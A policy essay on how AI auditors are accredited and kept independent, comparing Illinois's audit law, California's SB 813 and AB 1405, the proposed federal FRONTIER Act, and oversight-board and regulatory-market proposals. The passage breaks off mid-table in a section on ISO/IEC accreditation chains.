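# Capture and Independence in the Accreditation of AI Auditors

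## Who approves the auditors, and why it matters

An AI audit is an examination of an AI company's systems or safety practices by an outside person or organization, who reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Accreditation is the earlier decision that the auditor is competent and independent enough to do the job. Governments have begun to require AI audits before settling who should make that decision. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law does not assign any public body to approve the auditors.

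The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that took in more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's rules on the framework and accompanying disclosures.

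The Act's test of competence is one sentence long. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who know about the safety of frontier models (the most capable ones). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, though the Act does not define "financial interest". The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

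The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the senior staff responsible for them, and describe the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed. It must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they have, explain how the auditor manages conflicts, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

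Enforcement falls on the developer. From 2027 large developers must file disclosure statements with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those developers, but there is no matching list of auditors. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to have an independent audit, and up to $3 million for later violations. Presumably the Attorney General could argue that an audit by an unqualified firm does not count, but only after the audit, and the developer would pay the penalty. James and Chase Malackowski correctly observed in The Korea Times that the Act provides for no licence, registry or board to admit or discipline auditors. They founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they have a stake in how the profession develops.

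### Registration, licensing and accreditation

The public cannot look inside an AI developer, so it relies on an auditor who can. Most people cannot judge the auditor's competence either, so they rely on an accreditor to do it. In Illinois no accreditor does this, so only the developer judges the auditor's competence in advance, when it chooses whom to hire.

Governments use several words for an accreditor's work, which imply different degrees of judgement. Registration means entry on a public list after supplying required information, with little or no scrutiny of quality. An auditor may need a licence to do the work at all, or only for the law to recognize the audit. Designation gives some auditors a particular status. A draft of California's SB 813, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) analysed in July, combined a register with designation.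 Registered auditors would check compliance with state law, and the state would designate some of them as "independent verification organizations", able to judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum. The governor signed that bill and a companion registry law in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Accreditation is a formal finding that an auditor is competent and independent. The term covers licensing and designation, since both depend on such a finding, but not registration alone.

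### The stages of approval

To approve auditors, somebody has to turn "competent" and "independent" into tests that a candidate can pass or fail, and apparently small choices in those tests settle who can enter the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal with contributors from evaluators, universities and think tanks, notes, for example, that other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier AI developers that a specialist auditor could hardly stay below that threshold, whereas a large firm with thousands of other clients could do so easily. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher one.

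Candidates then apply, with evidence about their staff, methods, owners and clients. Brundage and colleagues propose that an accreditor check an organization's staff credentials and quality management systems, and add endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. An accreditor can also approve an auditor for only some kinds of work. Admitting a weak auditor is a more visible mistake than rejecting a good one, because a failed audit may eventually expose it, whereas nobody sees the audits that a rejected candidate would have done.

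When an auditor applies for renewal, the accreditor has a record of completed audits that it lacked the first time. It can have a second auditor repeat one of those audits with the same access and compare the results, a method that Brundage and colleagues suggest for inspections. Without some such check, renewal tends to become another review of the application form.

Suspension stops an auditor's work for a time and removal ends its approval. The July draft of SB 813 had the accreditor weigh five matters before taking either step:

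- failure to follow the appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentation in reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence.

The last of these leaves much to the accreditor's judgement, so a register that almost anyone can join may still require hard decisions about whom to remove. Those decisions are harder when few other auditors could take over the work. Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because they feared further concentration in that market.

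### Capture, error and expertise

Capture occurs when public decisions repeatedly put the interests of those they are meant to check ahead of the public's. An accreditor that misreads applications will sometimes favour developers and sometimes hurt them, while a captured accreditor consistently favours them. One bad approval is therefore weak evidence of capture. An outsider needs to see a series of decisions or know something about how the accreditor reached them.

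Capture, unlike bribery, requires no exchange. An official who depends on developers for technical knowledge, or hopes to work for one later, can sincerely come to share their views. Reviewers can also face pressure without being bribed. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let some Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft on the agency's behalf. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of those employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. These employees worked for the company under review, which an AI accreditor's staff presumably would not, so the figures are a better guide to how such pressure works than to how strong it would be in AI accreditation.

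Developers may properly take part in the approval process. They know how their models work and which audit procedures would expose model weights or trade secrets, so an accreditor that refused to hear them would probably write worse criteria. Their involvement becomes a problem when they control the decision instead of supplying evidence that other people can test. Brundage and colleagues ask that an oversight body's board have significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries, which leaves room for members from inside them.

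### Independent of whom?

Arguments about "independent" AI audits often treat two questions as one. The first is whether the auditor is independent of the developer, so that it can reach and publish unwelcome findings. The second is whether the accreditor is independent of developers, auditors and politicians, so that it can refuse or remove an auditor against their wishes. The Illinois rules on financial interests and payment address only the auditor's independence.

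*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) calls an audit "third-party" only if the people conducting it have no contractual relationship with the company they examine, and calls an audit by a contractor "second-party". By that usage, the Illinois law mandates second-party audits, since the developer retains and pays the auditor. The distinction matters because there is clear precedent for auditors being compromised when the audited party selects or pays them (Raji et al., *Outsider Oversight*, 2022).

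Money is only one form of dependence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or infrastructure provider. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so over time. In the paper's study of twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises, groups that designed the tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access never got beyond partial independence. The sample is small, comes from published documents, and includes no legally required audits. Still, an American evaluator whose access a developer can withdraw is in a similar position. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's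 registry, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

An auditor could be free of all these ties and still owe its approval to a board full of developers' nominees. Others besides developers also have a motive to influence such a board. Approved auditors benefit from criteria that keep rivals out, and a politician may want a particular company cleared or embarrassed for reasons unrelated to safety. Brundage and colleagues treat capture by a government and capture by industry as separate risks with separate remedies. Conversely, an accreditor of perfect integrity can approve auditors who then depend on developers for their next contract.

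### Who could do the work

An accreditor also needs auditors to accredit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues made the first broad count, identifying 438 people at 189 organizations with some connection to auditing algorithms. They surveyed 152 respondents and interviewed leading practitioners. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and just 7% of practitioners used a standardized framework and tools. Although 95% wanted the law to require audits, 75 respondents put formal accreditation of auditors last among their regulatory priorities. Costanza-Chock and colleagues acknowledged that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups, but still recommended that policymakers consider accreditation. The auditors surveyed had mostly examined systems for areas such as hiring, credit, insurance and social media, so the ranking is a weak guide to what frontier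 evaluators would want today.

Attempts to make AI auditing a profession came slowly. In late 2023, a new International Association of Algorithmic Auditors planned a code of conduct, training and eventually certification. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported that there were only a handful of reputable firms at the time. Nearly three years later, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found that more than half of the documents it covered did not specify the auditor's role.

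Specialist evaluators now do most of the outside evaluation of frontier models. Most are nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and government institutes in the US and Britain work alongside them. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that these groups probably had a few hundred full-time staff focused on frontier AI. The groups mainly test what models can do and how they behave. An Illinois audit instead assesses internal controls and compliance with written rules, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for outside assessment of AI developers' internal processes.

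Accounting firms routinely do that sort of audit in other industries. The Malackowskis think such firms will be able to hire technical staff but will struggle to fit frontier-model expertise into an assurance method that meets auditing standards. They also argue that many evaluators have research relationships with developers and that the Illinois Act forbids this. The second claim goes further than the Act's text, which forbids a financial interest and does not mention research. Certification and testing bodies are another source of auditors. Germany's TÜV organizations grew out of boiler inspection in the 1860s (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*), and some AI developers already buy conventional security audits. But certifiers need a detailed standard to certify against, and frontier AI has no generally accepted one.

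The pool of potential auditors is small partly because so many of the experts work for the developers. People who leave often keep shares that they cannot readily sell. Excluding all of them might leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and have everyone else disclose theirs. The Illinois Act does not make clear whether its ban covers individual staff, since the ban applies to the "third party" but the report must disclose the conflicts of that party's personnel. Legal risk also discourages entry, because an audit firm could be sued for losses far larger than its fees. Developers also largely decide who gets deep access to their models, and without access it is hard to acquire the competence that an auditor must demonstrate, so developers have some say over who could qualify even before they choose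 an auditor.

Demand for AI auditors has grown much faster than supply. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found evaluators working without uniform rules, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that funding, access and lines of reporting remained unsettled. Technology trade groups had earlier called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing California's registry bill. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the numbers give them some support. An accreditor would have few auditors to accredit and few people to assess them, because the people best able to judge a frontier auditor come from the same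 pool of a few hundred.

Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom wants government to set the safety outcomes and license private verifiers to certify that developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark take the same approach in a related proposal. Brundage and colleagues want a permanent body to oversee the auditors, with authority to set standards, inspect audits and revoke accreditation. Scholl argues that government approval will not make audits trustworthy as long as developers can choose and pay the auditor.

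## The case for licensing competing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, call their version of this idea "regulatory markets". Government decides how safe AI must be and requires developers to buy verification from a licensed private organization. Several verifiers compete for that business, each with its own methods, and government revokes the licence of any that does the job badly. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and officials know too little about AI to turn public demands into good technical rules, and that developers who regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. A regulatory market lets government set the goal and gives the technical work to specialists with a commercial reason to improve at it. Clark has a stake in the proposal because Anthropic would be a customer in such a market.

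Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, proposed a voluntary version in which developers that submit to a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard, licensing competing verifiers without fixing a testing method in law, and letting government revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves inadequate in practice.

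### How the market is meant to resist capture

Developers' greatest advantage over officials is their knowledge of technical detail. A long regulation on test procedures gives them many chances to win an exception that few outsiders would notice. A short public target, such as a maximum accident rate, is harder to weaken quietly, because people who know nothing about testing can see that the number has changed. A government that sets only the target therefore exposes less of its work to expert lobbying.

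This assumes that government can measure whether developers meet the target. It could do so for delivery drones, which crash often enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose the standard allowed one catastrophe for every 1,000 years of a model's use, and ten models each ran for ten years at five times that risk. There would still be about a 60% chance of no catastrophe, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the verifiers had done their job. Government would have to rely on substitutes such as near misses, security breaches and test results. Choosing good substitutes takes much of the technical knowledge that Hadfield and Clark say government lacks.

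Licensing several verifiers is supposed to help by letting government compare their findings. If a single inspectorate grows too friendly with developers, its reports may still look normal, but a verifier that finds nothing wrong where its rivals find serious faults is easier to spot. This works only if somebody sees both sets of findings and they concern the same developer or similar ones. Without that comparison, having more verifiers could make capture easier, since a developer that picks its own verifier needs only one lenient firm. There also have to be enough experts to staff several credible verifiers, which is doubtful when the specialist groups have only a few hundred people between them.

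Verifiers then compete on method. One that finds a cheaper or less intrusive way to establish that a model is safe can win clients without lowering the standard, and officials do not have to pick a test that may be obsolete within a year. I think this is the most attractive part of the proposal, because testing methods for frontier models go out of date quickly. The proposal depends on developers preferring better verification to easier verification, and critics object that developers who choose and pay their verifiers will prefer the easier kind. Ball's liability protection offers a partial answer. If the protection depends on certification by a licensed body, a developer has reason to avoid a verifier that might lose its licence. But the protection would also prevent some lawsuits, which are one way for outsiders to discover that a certification was worthless.

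The threat of losing a licence has to outweigh what a verifier can earn by being lenient. Suppose leniency would bring in an extra $10 million and carry a 5% chance of detection and revocation. A verifier interested only in money would be lenient unless its licence was worth more than $200 million. Competition weakens the threat because it lowers profits, and therefore the value of a licence. Issuing few licences would keep them valuable but leave government with few replacements for a bad verifier.

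Finally, the accreditor itself has to resist capture. Developers who can no longer influence test procedures may try to influence who gets a licence. Supporters can fairly reply that judging a handful of verifiers is a smaller job than examining every frontier model, so a small, expert public body might do it well. That body would still need its own evidence of how well the verifiers perform, because verifiers choose what to include in their reports.

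### California's SB 813

California has enacted a way of approving verifiers, but has not created the market that Hadfield and Clark describe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an amended version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, so accounts from before September that treat it as a failed bill are out of date. The law gives an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, the job of designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, but its summary still describes an abandoned draft that would have given this job to a new commission.

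An applicant must send the agency four things:

- its qualifications;
- enough information to show how it meets the designation criteria;
- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use;
- any documents the agency needs to check the application.

The third item comes closest to a regulatory market, since applicants propose their own methods. However, the agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, which may favour applicants with conventional methods.

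The agency will write the detailed criteria after consulting working groups that include engineers from AI companies. At a minimum, it must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable metrics and methods, and whether it employs or engages people with enough technical expertise. It must also consider how the applicant manages conflicts of interest and whether it is independent of the company under assessment. An IVO is independent if it does not depend on that company or its affiliates for its operations or management, and the company does not control its conclusions. The company may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. SB 813 gives the agency more discretion than the Illinois Act, which flatly bans financial interests, because the agency considers whether the IVO keeps financial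 relationships from affecting its judgement.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must consider six matters. Five closely follow the July draft's list, from failure to follow standards to conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence, though the item on misrepresentation now covers false statements in the application. The sixth is cybersecurity lapses, a sensible addition because IVOs may handle developers' secrets. None of the six directly concerns whether systems that an IVO assessed favourably later proved unsafe. The agency could treat a bad record as evidence of incompetence, but it would have to make that argument itself.

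Each IVO must report once a year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. In the report, the IVO summarizes its standards and methods, describes changes in its governance or funding that could affect its independence, and updates the information in its application. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes and justifies the redactions. It does not have to report how many systems it assessed, what it found, or what happened to those systems afterwards, although the agency would need that information to tell a rigorous verifier from a lenient one.

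Legislators also weakened the incentive for developers to use IVOs. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the original draft was much closer to Ball's proposal. The Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year periods. If one of them had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A law firm's summary on Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a developer's favour. The provision does not mention IVOs, so a developer could apparently get the same benefit by using an auditor without that status, as long as the auditor followed an identified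 standard.

The enacted law also drops the three-year period without setting another fixed one. Unless the agency adds an expiry date, an IVO keeps its designation until it gives it up or the agency acts against it. That puts the burden on the agency to find fault, whereas a renewal date would require the IVO to show that it still deserved approval. The law sets no minimum or maximum number of IVOs and no deadline for designating the first.

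SB 813 differs from a regulatory market in two larger ways. It sets no safety outcome for IVOs to verify, and it expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO. Illinois requires audits but does not approve auditors, which is nearly the reverse of California's approach.

### The California registry and the governor's deadlines

AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" to register. This means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an auditor to supply its name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any certifications, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. It must name the auditing standards it uses and explain the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate or reliable. The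 Government Operations Agency will publish this information with a registration number and a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law does not require the agency to assess the quality of an auditor's methods before registering it.

The main duties begin after registration. Auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist, assign staff who together have the necessary skills, and keep their records for ten years. They may not audit their own work or take on an audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The law also limits the movement of staff between auditors and the companies they audit. Each audit report must cover:

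- the audit's scope, results and supporting documentation;
- possible remedies for any deficiencies;
- whether the company followed its own safety standards within the scope of the audit;
- gaps in evidence or access.

The requirement to disclose gaps in access could be valuable, because a favourable report would otherwise not show that the developer had withheld information. But under AB 1405 the auditor only has to give the report to the company it audited, and neither has to publish it.

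Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency can investigate and remove an auditor after giving written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards automatically satisfy most of the independence and reporting rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. Accounting firms and specialist evaluators will therefore compete for the same work under partly different rules and disciplinary bodies.

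On 18 September, Newsom brought several deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order requires the registry to open by December 2027. Secondary accounts differ on the new dates, and the summary on Mondaq gives both May 2027 and December 2027 for the registry.

| Step | Deadline or start date in the law | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes IVO application requirements, criteria and removal procedures | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
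| Agency sets up the auditor registry and begins registration | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on audits by unregistered auditors begins | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Auditors will thus be able to register for about a year before registration becomes compulsory.

The order may matter more for what it could add to SB 813. Newsom gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to advise him on whether large frontier developers should have to host IVOs inside their laboratories for periodic audits. He also asked about having an IVO verify that a "kill switch" for frontier models works, and about independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Any of these would guarantee IVOs customers, which the present law does not. The last would also let an IVO decide which standards are adequate for the verification. In a regulatory market, by contrast,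 government sets the standard because a private verifier might prefer one that its clients can easily meet.

Other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia's legislators turned a licensing bill into a study due in November 2026, and Connecticut has chosen a pilot with up to five IVOs. The pilot could test whether officials can tell good applicants from bad ones, but with so few verifiers it would test competition only to a limited extent.

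### The FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed something much closer to a regulatory market. Their *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. The duties are tiered, and a developer must pass both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a tier.

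| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit, with no licence required of the auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The rules on the auditor's competence, financial interests and pay closely match those in Illinois. An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. They are good enough under the bill if they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

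That is the kind of public outcome Fathom wants, but it is much harder to measure than an accident rate. Two competent IVOs could examine the same model and disagree because one expected it to cure more diseases. Developers also have a strong incentive to supply optimistic forecasts of the benefits, because under this definition a larger expected benefit justifies a larger risk.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences, with advice from expert panels, and would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules. Applicants would submit a plan covering:

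- their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods;
- how they would prescribe corrective action and check that a developer carried it out;
- how their methods would keep pace with changes in frontier AI;
- any subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone doing the assessments.

The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The bill does not write one testing method into law, as Fathom rightly says, but the Under Secretary's view of good methods would still matter a great deal, because an IVO could lose its licence for departing from its approved plan in a way that materially impaired its work. An official who approved only familiar plans could prevent most of the competition on method.

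The bill is less definite about conflicts of interest for IVOs than for ordinary auditors. Its bans on financial interests and on pay that depends on results appear only in the provision on yearly compliance audits. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write the conflict rules, which must require them to report their funding and revenue sources and to audit their own personnel and leadership. I expect those rules to ban result-based pay too, but the bill does not guarantee it, and a later Under Secretary could loosen the rules. Putting the ban in the statute would be safer, particularly because IVOs would have the more consequential job.

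Once licensed, an IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to issue a supplementary report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to restrict or suspend the model.

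The bill ties an IVO's licence to results more firmly than SB 813 does. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO could keep it by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the models failed because the developer did not act on that advice. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. It may also encourage them to list every weakness they can think of, which would protect their licences but make the serious warnings harder to find. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, obsolete methods and a loss of independence from the AI industry.

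The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This is probably the bill's best protection against a lenient verifier, because the government would not have to wait for a catastrophe to use it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on the number and capacity of IVOs, barriers to entry and threats to their independence.

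Revoking licences would be the main way to discipline IVOs. The bill sets fines for developers that break the verification rules but none for IVOs. It also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Firms may need some such protection to enter the field, but it removes a check that would work even if the accreditor were captured.

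The timetable creates another weakness. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. An Under Secretary who rejected every applicant, or worked slowly, could postpone the requirement indefinitely. A developer that wanted to avoid verification could therefore urge the Under Secretary to set a very high bar, and present this as a concern for quality, instead of trying to get a friendly IVO licensed.

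Even with licensed IVOs, the market would have very few buyers. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, expects the bill to affect only a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Even fewer would fall into the tier that needs an IVO. If there were five such developers and five IVOs, an IVO might depend on a single client.

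The bill as introduced would also stop states from imposing new substantive auditing and verification obligations on AI developers. That would probably block Illinois's audit requirement. California's two laws look safer because they regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them.

Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred that day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills cleared by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her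 new version would override only less strict state AI laws and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse and need reintroduction.

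## The case for a standing body above the auditors

SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both leave the approval of auditors to executive officials, who answer to a governor or a president. Other proposals give the job to a permanent organization that does nothing else. Supporters care at least as much about oversight in the years after approval as about who gets approved, because somebody has to read an auditor's working papers and decide whether they support its conclusions. Some supporters want to create a new organization, while others would rely on the accreditation bodies that already oversee product testers and certifiers.

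### A new oversight board

The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the US Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing a lucrative client. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects samples of firms' audits and can bar firms or individuals from the work. It answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its members.

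In 2022, *Outsider Oversight* drew on that experience to argue for an oversight board for AI audits, inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board would decide what an audit must cover, whether auditors have to rotate between companies, whether they may sell other services to the companies they audit, and how to discipline those who break the rules. It might also vet auditors before they get access to a developer's systems. A developer that cites trade secrets to keep an auditor out has a weaker case if a public body has vetted the auditor and the auditor will work through a controlled interface instead of taking a copy of the model.

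*Outsider Oversight* reviews two studies that suggest inspection improves audits in accounting. One found that PCAOB inspections raised audit quality by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. The other found better audits among auditors the PCAOB could inspect than among those it was not allowed to inspect, mostly auditors of foreign companies. The uninspected auditors also worked in different legal systems, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. Accounting has enough firms to lose its weakest ones, but an inspector that drove out two or three specialist AI evaluators might leave some developers with nobody qualified to audit them.

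An inspector can also improve the auditors who stay. When food safety inspectors observed the same conditions, they disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomized trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. AI evaluators share fewer rules than food inspectors, so they probably disagree at least as often. A board that saw many evaluators' work could find out where they disagree and why, which no single evaluator can do.

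Brundage and colleagues call their version an "auditor of auditors". Besides inspecting auditors and withdrawing their credentials, it could fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. A government would have the final say on its standards, but the body would be a private nonprofit so that it could pay more than government salaries. It would have to compete with evaluators and developers for the same few hundred people. Brundage and colleagues cite other private bodies with public authority as precedents, including FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the electrical grid.

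The board would have to write standards for a technology that changes within months. If it prescribes particular tests, auditors may follow an obsolete checklist that developers have learned to pass, but leaving the tests open lets developers look for an auditor with convenient opinions. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change. This probably makes inspection more important, because an auditor that chooses its own methods cannot defend a bad audit by showing that it followed a prescribed list.

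*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how inspection might work. Its proposed oversight body would examine a random selection of audits, along with those that had the most serious consequences or drew credible complaints. The body would accept an audit, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. An auditor would get a deadline to fix minor problems and would have to redo unsupported analysis at its own expense. An auditor with serious or repeated failures could not take new work while the body reviewed its status. These intermediate penalties matter in a small field, because a body whose only sanction was to close down one of five auditors might never use it.

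Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each approval to defined kinds of work, so an organization approved to evaluate AI tutors could not assess cyberattack capabilities. The oversight body would never evaluate AI systems itself, because it would then be competing with the organizations it judges.

Brundage and colleagues would have one body write the standards, apply them and punish violations. Kalkar and colleagues would divide power among several bodies. One would set the standards, research institutions would test evaluation methods, an arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and a separately governed administrator would handle the money and assign auditors to companies. Developers that captured the standard-setters would still face an inspector they did not control. But each of these bodies would need expert staff, and after a failed audit each could plausibly blame another.

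### Defences against capture

Brundage and colleagues want many of the board's members to come from outside both the AI industry and the auditing industry. Developers may want lenient auditors, and established auditors may want rules that keep out rivals, so a board made up of the two groups could trade lenient audits for protection from competition. But it is hard to find outsiders who can follow a technical dispute. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found that evaluators and developers' staff share social networks and hold similar views about which AI risks matter. Outside members who depend on technical staff from that circle may absorb its assumptions even if no developer lobbies them.

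California's legislators drafted a board of this kind and then dropped it. The version of SB 813 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July would have created a seven-member commission. Two members would have come from businesses that develop or deploy AI, one from academia and one from civil society, and one would have represented workers. The other two would have been the attorney general and the president of the state's Board of Accountancy, or their deputies. The two business members could not have outvoted the other five, and might have come from companies that use AI rather than develop it, such as banks. The bill gave no seat to specialist evaluators, but it gave one to the regulator of the accounting firms that will compete with them.

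A second defence is to draw money from several sources, so that the body doesn't depend on any one funder. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and keeps its research and review committees independent of both funders. But making payment compulsory matters more than having many funders. If five developers each volunteered a fifth of the budget, any of them could threaten to withdraw that fifth. The PCAOB depends heavily on the companies whose auditors it oversees, but the law compels them to pay, and the SEC approves the budget. A compulsory levy on AI developers would give each developer much less leverage than voluntary funding would give each donor, even if the donors were a more varied group.

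Brundage and colleagues would also let several governments appoint and remove board members, to guard against capture by any one of them. Suppose five governments each appointed two members of a ten-member board. A government that wanted a favour for its national champion would have appointed only two of the ten. But Brundage and colleagues leave open whether governments would act jointly or separately. If any of the five could remove any member, each member would have to keep all five content, and would be more exposed to political pressure than under a single appointing authority. Shared appointments also could not stop a government from ceasing to recognize the board's decisions, since the board's legal powers in each country would come from that country's legislature.

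### The accreditation chain that already exists

Building such a board would take years, but accreditation bodies in many industries already do some of what it would do. They assess testing laboratories, inspectors and certifiers using published criteria, repeated visits and formal appeals. Kalkar and colleagues argue that such a body need not be governmental, citing ABET, a nonprofit that has long accredited American engineering and computing degrees through expert peer review.

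*Outsider Oversight* also supports part of this case. In every audit scheme it surveyed where a company chose and paid its own third-party auditor, the auditor needed some form of accreditation. The evidence for government licensing was weaker. Several studies found that tighter or looser licensing of accountants had no meaningful effect on their quality, and stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' average outcomes. Licensing also tends to reduce the supply of services, which would be a serious problem for AI auditing. *Outsider Oversight* therefore favors accreditation through a professional organization overseen by a public board.

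The existing chain uses standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A developer that wants a certificate for its AI management first sets up policies, responsibilities and risk assessments that meet ISO/IEC 42001. It then hires a certification body, which audits those arrangements and issues the certificate if they pass. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial, and accreditation bodies evaluate one another.

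| Under review | Reviewer | Standard it must meet |
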